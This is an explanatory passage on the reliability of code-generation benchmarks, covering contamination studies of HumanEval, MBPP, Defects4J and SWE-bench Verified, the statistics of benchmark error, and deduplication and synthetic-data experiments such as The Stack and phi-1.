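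HumanEvo, a set of 400 Python and Java tasks, restores each project to its state just before a programmer added the function the model must write. Seven models scored 10.0% to 61.1% higher when given the latest version of the project instead. The latest version can also lack useful code that someone has since deleted, but on balance it made the tasks easier.

### HumanEval and MBPP in the training data

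Modern language models train on so much of GitHub that the people testing them can't choose which code to hold out for testing, and the training data may contain the benchmark itself. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP in two public corpora, the Pile (a mixture of text and code) and the Stack.

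1. They compared each solution with every passage of the same length in the relevant parts of the corpus, using edit distance, and kept the 500 closest.
2. They ran Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs, on those 500. It compares syntax trees, so it can recognise a program whose variables have new names.
3. They took the higher of the two similarity scores and counted a solution as seen if it reached 100, a perfect match.

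| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 500 |
| Solution seen in the Pile | 20 (12.2%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| Solution seen in the Stack | 31 (18.9%) | 104 (20.8%) |
| StarCoderBase, all problems | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| StarCoderBase, solution seen in the Stack | 64.5% | 71.2% |
| StarCoderBase, other problems | 22.6% | 33.8% |

StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack, whose creators had used text matching to remove both benchmarks. On each benchmark, the model still scored about eight points lower on problems it had not seen than it did overall.

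Riddell and colleagues tested whether the 104 seen MBPP problems were simply easier, since short, common functions are more likely to turn up in a corpus. They used CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contains only two of the 104 solutions. CodeGen-NL solved 19.6% of all MBPP problems but 11.5% of those 104. The problems were, if anything, harder than average for a model trained on almost none of their solutions, so StarCoderBase may have gained more than eight points from contamination.

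The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Of the 20 solutions in the Pile, 16 were also in the Stack, so the training data for CodeGen-NL and StarCoderBase included solutions to many of the same problems.

Even a perfect match between a reference solution and the training data doesn't prove that the model memorized the solution. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns `n - 1`. Similar programs appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model still got the problem wrong. A function that subtracts 1 can serve many purposes, and nothing in the code connects it with that question.

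*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared StarCoder's and LLaMA's scores on examples from their training data with their scores on slightly altered versions. The scores did not differ significantly when the models had seen only the description, only the code, or both in separate places. When the two had appeared together, similarity scores for generated code were 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals. The alterations might have made some examples harder, but that would have affected the other comparisons too.

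Riddell and colleagues searched only for code. StarCoderBase probably did well on many of the problems whose solutions it had already seen because those solutions came with a comment or a descriptive function name.

Yang and colleagues also added test examples to the training data of smaller models, which they trained from scratch. The added examples gave no significant benefit once the models were trained further on the task. Contamination may therefore have mattered less on the older benchmarks, which came with large training sets, than it does when researchers prompt a model without training it further.

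Studies differ on whether previously seen problems affect how models rank. Riddell and colleagues found that removing these problems did not change the order, but they compared only three models. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that rankings differ between contaminated and uncontaminated datasets. Rankings can also differ between datasets for other reasons, such as the kinds of problem each contains.

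### Contest problems from before and after the cutoff

When a company doesn't publish its training data, researchers can't search it for test problems. They can instead test the model on problems published after its cutoff date, when its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this possible by collecting 511 programming contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024 and recording the date of each contest.

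DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released around September 2023, solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode but almost none of the September problems. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its November 2023 training cutoff.

The DeepSeek models' scores most likely dropped on later LeetCode problems because their training data included earlier ones. The later problems are unlikely to have been harder, since other models' scores on the same problems showed no such drop. The DeepSeek models' own scores were also fairly stable on problems from AtCoder, another contest site. The size of the drop is less certain, because the benchmark has only about 20 LeetCode problems per month.

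*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tests whether a model does better on problems that appear more often on GitHub within each period, rather than comparing old problems with new ones. In the table, a value above 1 means the model does better on the problems that appear more often, and a value of 1 means there is no relationship between its performance and how often a problem appears.

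| Model and problems | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.044 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3.5, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | 1.000 |

On the contest site Codeforces, the relationship between a problem's popularity and GPT-4's success disappears for problems published after the model's training cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier, the relationship should have continued. GPT-3.5 shows a much smaller change. The result for Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming problems, is harder to interpret, because a model that solved hardly any of the newer problems would also produce a value of 1, which indicates no relationship.

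*Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) found that code models generally did better on recent code than on code from their training period. One possible reason is that programmers now write some code with AI assistants, which makes it more like the code that models produce. So if a model scores as well on recent code as on older code, that is only weak evidence that contamination didn't affect the older score.

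### Memorised bug fixes in Defects4J

The bug fixes in Defects4J have been public since 2014, so models have had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of the Defects4J repositories were in the Stack.

One test for memorisation gives each model part of a repaired file and checks whether the model predicts the next five tokens exactly. The test is repeated at many points in each file, and the results are compared with those for Java projects from 2024. The comparison is needed because programmers write so many standard phrases that some matches are normal even in unfamiliar code.

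| Model | Defects4J | New Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi, 6B | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44% | 38% |

CodeGen-Multi also completed one repaired function word for word, including the programmer's comments. This is much stronger evidence of recall than finding the repository in the Stack.

The percentages don't show how many fixes a model remembered. A repaired file usually differs from the faulty one by only a few lines, so a model that had memorised the faulty version would score almost as high. The new projects may also be less predictable for other reasons. A low percentage doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a misplaced line break is enough to prevent a match. Ramos and colleagues recommended also testing on newer bugs, such as those in GitBug-Java, on which CodeGen-Multi scored 55%.

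*ASAD* (2026) cites these results as evidence that newer models memorise less. It also presents a repair system, whose best repair rate on Defects4J with Llama 3 and Mistral models was 32.5%, and argues that a model that had memorised the fixes would repair nearly all the bugs. The second argument is weak, because a model could have memorised a third of the fixes and failed on the rest.

### The same problem in different words

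Filters that compare text or names can miss a problem that someone has rewritten. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public. For example, MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does this with different code.

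Researchers used embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test problem, then had a language model judge whether each pair set the same task. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. Together, the standard filters they tried removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates, and one that approximates Jaccard similarity removed practically none.

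The 100% figure depends partly on the number of candidates checked. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs, and with 100 candidates from each training dataset, that rate alone could give almost every problem a false match. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. MBPP's problems are also so basic that any large collection of Python code would probably contain most of them.

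Estimates of contamination vary widely with the definition and the detection method. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage detection tool flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems, while Riddell and colleagues found 20.8% of them in the Stack.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how such duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on one half of MBPP and testing it on both halves.

| Training examples | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
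|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 17 points | 9 points |
| Rewritten problems | 2 points | 7 points |

Scores on related benchmarks such as HumanEval generally did not improve, so the model had apparently learned something specific to MBPP's style or range of problems. If so, removing the problems a model has seen doesn't fully correct its score, because having seen them can also help it solve the rest. The gains from rewritten problems are hard to explain in detail, since those problems should have helped at least as much with the half they came from.

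### How much contamination matters on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit showed that models could recall some gold patches from SWE-bench Verified. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for the same kind of recall by revealing an issue piece by piece before the model sees any of the project's code. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to benchmark scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

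Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how seeing the code beforehand affects scores in *BenchChecker*. They first tested whether a model had seen a repository by asking it to complete phrases that recur there but are rare elsewhere. Then they checked whether each fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. They counted a task as contaminated if both were true. On three models with public training data, this method identified contaminated tasks fairly reliably.

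The table shows results for the top system on the leaderboard in October 2025, which used the model Doubao-Seed. The times are developers' estimates of how long each task would take.

| Time | All tasks solved | Clean tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
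| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

The system's score is 4.1 points lower on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark, but a larger share of the clean tasks are long. With the same mix of task lengths as the full benchmark, it would have scored about 77.6% on them, a drop of only 1.2 points. Most of the 4.1-point drop therefore comes from harder tasks rather than from contamination.

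Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder, because all ten leading systems did at least 20% worse, in relative terms, on the clean tasks of one to four hours. For the top system, the difference is about two tasks out of 25. The ten results are also far from independent, because seven of the systems used Claude 4 models and faced the same tasks.

Across all the tasks, the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. The early models solved few tasks, so a handful of remembered fixes could have made a large difference to their scores. A stronger model gains nothing from remembering a fix if it would have solved the task anyway.

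## Do more samples make a benchmark score more reliable?

More test tasks make a score more precise, but they don't remove an error that affects a fixed share of the tasks. If a model passes half its tasks, chance typically moves its score by about four percentage points on 164 tasks and by less than a fifth of a point on 100,000. Broken tests that lower the score by five points on the smaller set will do the same on the larger one if they affect the same share of tasks. Enlarging the training corpus changes the model rather than the measurement. In one controlled experiment, removing near-duplicates from the training code improved models about as much as training on almost four times as much code.

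### Error from chance

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its creators could have chosen, and another set of equally hard tasks would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary collection. The standard error then measures how far a score typically lands from the model's average over that whole collection. If each task is simply passed or failed, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is

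SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so for a score of 50% it runs from about 42% to 58%. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

This error comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from randomness in the model's answers. More attempts per task reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and randomness in its answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance. On 164 such tasks, averaging four attempts at each would cut the standard error from 3.9 to 2.8 points, but no number of attempts could bring it below 2.3.

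Some researchers avoid the randomness by having the model always give its most likely answer. A task the model would solve 60% of the time then usually counts as a full pass, and one it would solve 40% of the time as a full failure. In the same example, the standard error is no lower than with one random attempt per task.

### Error that stays the same at any size

Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks, but one task in ten has a broken test that rejects every program. If those tasks are otherwise typical, the expected score is 0.9 × 50 = 45%, five points too low. The last column of the table combines this shift with the standard error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

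| Tasks | Example | Standard error | Shift from broken tests | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | HumanEval | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2,294 | SWE-bench | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | a large mined test set | 0.16 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With 164 tasks, the confidence interval around a score of 45% runs from about 37% to 53%, which includes the true value. With 100,000 tasks, it runs from 44.7% to 45.3%, and a reader who trusted it would confidently rule out the true value.

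The two errors are equal when n = p(1 − p)/b², where b is the shift. At p = 0.5, that is 100 tasks for a shift of five points and 2,500 for a shift of one point. Beyond that size, checking the tests reduces the total error more than adding tasks can. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that more than a quarter of its tasks were broken, so a tenth is not an extreme share.

In their survey of code benchmarks, Cao and colleagues show an MBPP problem with plainly wrong tests. The task is to count the capital letters in a string. The tests give 1 as the correct answer for both "PYthon" and "BigData", but each has two capitals, so a correct program fails.

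Wrong passes and wrong failures don't necessarily cancel out. If 5% of all verdicts are reversed at random, a model with a true score of 50% still scores 50%, because it gains as many passes as it loses. A model with a true score of 90% scores 86%, because it loses more passes than it gains.

None of these faults would change the order of two models. If a tenth of the tests reject every answer, true scores of 80% and 40% become 72% and 36%. The order changes when a fault favours one model over another, as the use of comments in place of real queries probably did in CodeSearchNet.

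### Many tasks from few repositories

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent. But SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from only 12 repositories, and a model that does well on some Django tasks will probably do well on many of the others. So each additional Django task adds less information than a task from a new project would.

If every repository supplies m tasks, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent tasks:

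effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how much more alike results are within a repository than across repositories, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). SWE-bench averages about 191 tasks per repository, so even a small ρ of 0.05 would reduce its 2,294 tasks to the equivalent of 218 independent tasks and raise the standard error from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Adding unlimited tasks from the same 12 repositories would lower the standard error only to 3.2 points. The value of 0.05 is an illustration, and 12 repositories are too few to estimate ρ well.

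Miller gives a formula for the standard error that uses the actual scores and allows for groups of unequal size. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. Researchers therefore have to calculate the effect of grouping for each benchmark. FunCom's results suggest that grouping can matter for code too, because scores varied from one project split to the next despite the very large test sets.

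Whether to account for the grouping of tasks by project also depends on the claim. A researcher can treat the Django tasks as separate draws when measuring how well a model repairs Django, but has, in effect, a sample of 12 projects when measuring how well it repairs Python software in general.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Researchers usually want to know which of two models is better, and finding out takes fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out in the difference between the scores. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better.

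Suppose two models each score about 50% on the same 500 tasks. Model A solves 30 tasks that model B fails, and B solves 20 that A fails, so A leads by two points. The standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points if the scores came from separate sets of tasks, but comparing the models task by task reduces it to 1.4 points. Two separate sets would each need about 2,500 tasks to reach the same standard error. A's lead is still only 1.4 times its standard error, less than the 1.96 that researchers normally require.

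Miller also estimates that a comparison needs 969 tasks to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. But the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences between the models, which should be 1/12 under its own assumptions. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 730. The calculation also leaves out the models' randomness. With a single random attempt at each task, the number of tasks needed rises to about 3,600.

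The next table uses the corrected figure. It gives the smallest difference, in points, that a comparison would detect 80% of the time if the tasks were independent and ranged evenly in difficulty, and if the two models' chances of success had a correlation of 0.5 across the tasks.

| Tasks | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 2,294 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
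| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With one attempt each, two such models would get different results on about 42% of the tasks. Leading models often disagree on far fewer tasks, which makes them easier to compare. If their results differ on only 10% of 500 tasks, a comparison can detect a score gap as small as about four points, instead of eight.

Miller therefore recommends publishing the difference between models' scores and the standard error of that difference, alongside the scores themselves. Cao and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the evaluations they surveyed ran the experiment only once.

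### What happened when the training code changed

Experiments that change the training code but keep the test the same can show whether larger corpora made models better at programming. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) trained small models, each with 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on different selections of Python code from GitHub. The models had the same design and each processed about 236 billion tokens, so those trained on smaller selections repeated the same code more often.

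One selection had only code with permissive licences, which put few restrictions on reuse, and the other had code with any licence or none. For each selection, the team trained one model after removing exact copies and another after also removing near-duplicates, defined as files with a Jaccard similarity above 0.85. The sizes are from before some further filtering.

| Python training code | Size | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 |
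|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 191 GB | 10.99 | 27.21 | 11.60 |
| Permissive, near-duplicates removed | 80 GB | 13.94 | 37.00 | 15.94 |
| All licences | 738 GB | 13.11 | 36.67 | 17.41 |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | – | 16.60 | 44.00 | 22.99 |

Expanding the dataset from permissively licensed code to code under all licences raised every score, whether or not near-duplicates had been removed. But removing near-duplicates helped about as much, and the 80 GB selection roughly matched the 738 GB one, scoring slightly higher on HumanEval and slightly lower on MBPP.

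The team trained one model per selection and reported no error bars, but a later check for contamination gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers found benchmark prompts in some of the training files, removed those files and retrained two of the models. Only one file in the all-licences selection had contained an MBPP prompt, yet the retrained model's MBPP score fell from 22.99 to 21.82. One file can hardly have caused that, so differences of about a point probably mean little. Removing near-duplicates produced a larger gain, raising pass@1 by between 3.0 and 5.6 points.

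Allamanis had found that removing duplicates from the training data barely improved code completion. The two results don't contradict each other, because his model was older and much smaller in scope, and he measured how well it predicted single tokens instead of whole working programs.

Size is even harder to interpret in newer corpora, because some include every past version of a file. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. No two versions are identical, so a filter for exact copies removes none of them. The near-duplicate filter used for The Stack reduces the 19 copies to about two, but about half the time it keeps an old version.

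The filter also does not prevent contamination. In SWE-bench's repositories, a fix that solves a benchmark task survives in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed, and the version the filter keeps may be one of them. Chopra did not train any models, so the effect of this repetition on a model's ability is unknown.

### phi-1 and its exercises

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for quality over quantity. They asked GPT-4 to rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples of Python code, trained a simple classifier on the ratings, and used it to select 6 billion tokens from a collection of 35 billion.

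A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered collection stopped improving at 12.19% on HumanEval, after about 200 billion tokens. The same kind of model reached 17.68% on the selected code with less than half as much training. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 20.12%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these scores correspond to 20, 29 and 33 problems solved. The first gain, of nine problems, would pass a usual significance test only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 20 problems. The paper doesn't report how many differed.

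The full model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and scored 29% on HumanEval after training on the selected code and the textbooks. After further training on about 880,000 short Python exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, it scored 50.6%. StarCoder, which was 12 times larger and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6%, or about 41% with a special prompt.

The exercises have the same form as HumanEval problems, so the jump raised suspicion of contamination. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for shared sequences of 13 words and found four, all false alarms.

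That check is weak evidence. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems until a search for shared word sequences no longer detected them. Training on the rewritten problems raised CodeLlama 13B's score from 36.0% to 81.1%. They also found rewritten HumanEval problems in several public training sets, including sets written by language models, but did not test phi-1's exercises. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who altered examples from StarCoder's training data.)

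Gunasekar and colleagues also ran a stricter check that compared the exercises with the HumanEval problems by meaning and syntax tree. At the tightest setting, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match. The team removed the matching exercises, about 5% of the total, and retrained phi-1.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1, matches removed | StarCoder with special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
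| With a close match | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The retrained model's total score did not change. After the team removed 40% of the exercises, phi-1 scored 45.1%, still ahead of StarCoder. The researchers conclude that contamination doesn't explain the improvement, and the result shows that phi-1 didn't depend on close copies of the test problems.

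But phi-1's whole lead comes from the problems that resemble its exercises. On the other 93 problems, it solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27. The exercises seem to have taught phi-1 the kinds of problem in HumanEval, which would raise its score there without an equal gain elsewhere. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* describes a similar pattern in other synthetic training data, which resemble HumanEval and MBPP more than they resemble LBPP, a newer test in the same format. In one case it reports, the HumanEval score rose by 9% while the LBPP score stayed the same.

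A second test supports the same conclusion. A separate team wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, yet Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher.

Matching StarCoder was still a considerable achievement for such a small model. It is good evidence that well-chosen training data can replace a lot of ordinary code, although GPT-3.5, which generated the textbooks and exercises, was itself trained on an enormous corpus.

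### What large test sets do better

The best argument for a large test set is that it can measure how well a model handles rare kinds of tasks, which an overall score hides. If 1% of programming tasks involve, say, dates before 1900, a benchmark of 500 tasks has about five of them, too few to tell whether a model handles such cases, while one of 100,000 has about 1,000.

Comparing scores within a benchmark, such as by programming language, also requires many tasks. If 500 tasks cover ten languages equally, each language has 50 tasks and its score has a standard error of about seven points. With 100,000 tasks in total, the standard error falls to half a point. The same applies to types of bug, lengths of program or levels of difficulty. SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks that developers expected to take more than four hours, too few to measure performance on tasks that long.

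Large sets can also reveal small improvements. A developer who makes ten changes to a model, each of which raises the score by half a point, would miss all of them on HumanEval and might discard them. A constant fault in the scoring matters less when comparing two versions of a model, as long as it affects both equally.

A large dataset can use labels from running the code instead of proxy labels. CodeNet, which IBM released in 2021, has about 14 million programs that people submitted to programming contest sites, each with the site's verdict from running it. Researchers can use it to test, for example, whether a model can tell working programs from failing ones. However, the verdicts are only as reliable as the sites' tests, and many of the programs are attempts at the same problems. As with tasks from one repository, the number of different problems limits how much researchers can learn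 from the 14 million programs.

When nobody can run the code, researchers can score the whole set automatically and have people check a few hundred randomly chosen answers. They can use the checked answers to estimate and correct the error in the automatic scores, though the small sample limits how precise the correction can be. The remaining answers cover rare cases and let researchers break down the results.

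### Are larger benchmarks less carefully made?

The survey by Cao and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how researchers build code benchmarks. Of the 672 benchmarks from 2014 to 2025:

- 67.1% did not remove duplicates, or their papers didn't mention it.
- 79.8% did not address contamination.
- 46% had no quality check, such as a person reading the tasks or someone running the code.

Among the benchmarks that score answers with tests, 85% did not consider how much of the code the tests exercise.

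These figures probably overstate the neglect. The researchers counted a step as missing if a benchmark's paper didn't mention it, so a team that removed duplicates without saying so counts as not having done it. Some percentages also seem to come from an earlier version of the survey with 572 benchmarks. For instance, the survey gives the 409 benchmarks that use Python as 71.5%, which is their share of 572.

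The survey doesn't show whether size and quality are related. It breaks its results down by year but not by number of tasks, so the benchmarks without quality checks could be mostly large, mostly small or neither. Its examples show that small, handwritten benchmarks also have faults. MBPP, for example, includes the same sorting problem twice and a reference solution that calls an undefined function.

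Cao and colleagues emphasise that the number of flawed benchmarks keeps growing. This is mainly because researchers publish many more benchmarks. People checked at least some of the data in 84 of the 210 benchmarks from 2024 (40%) and in 193 of the 316 from 2025 (61%). The share that ignored contamination fell slightly, from 79% to 75%, but the share that removed duplicates also fell, from 34% to 29%.
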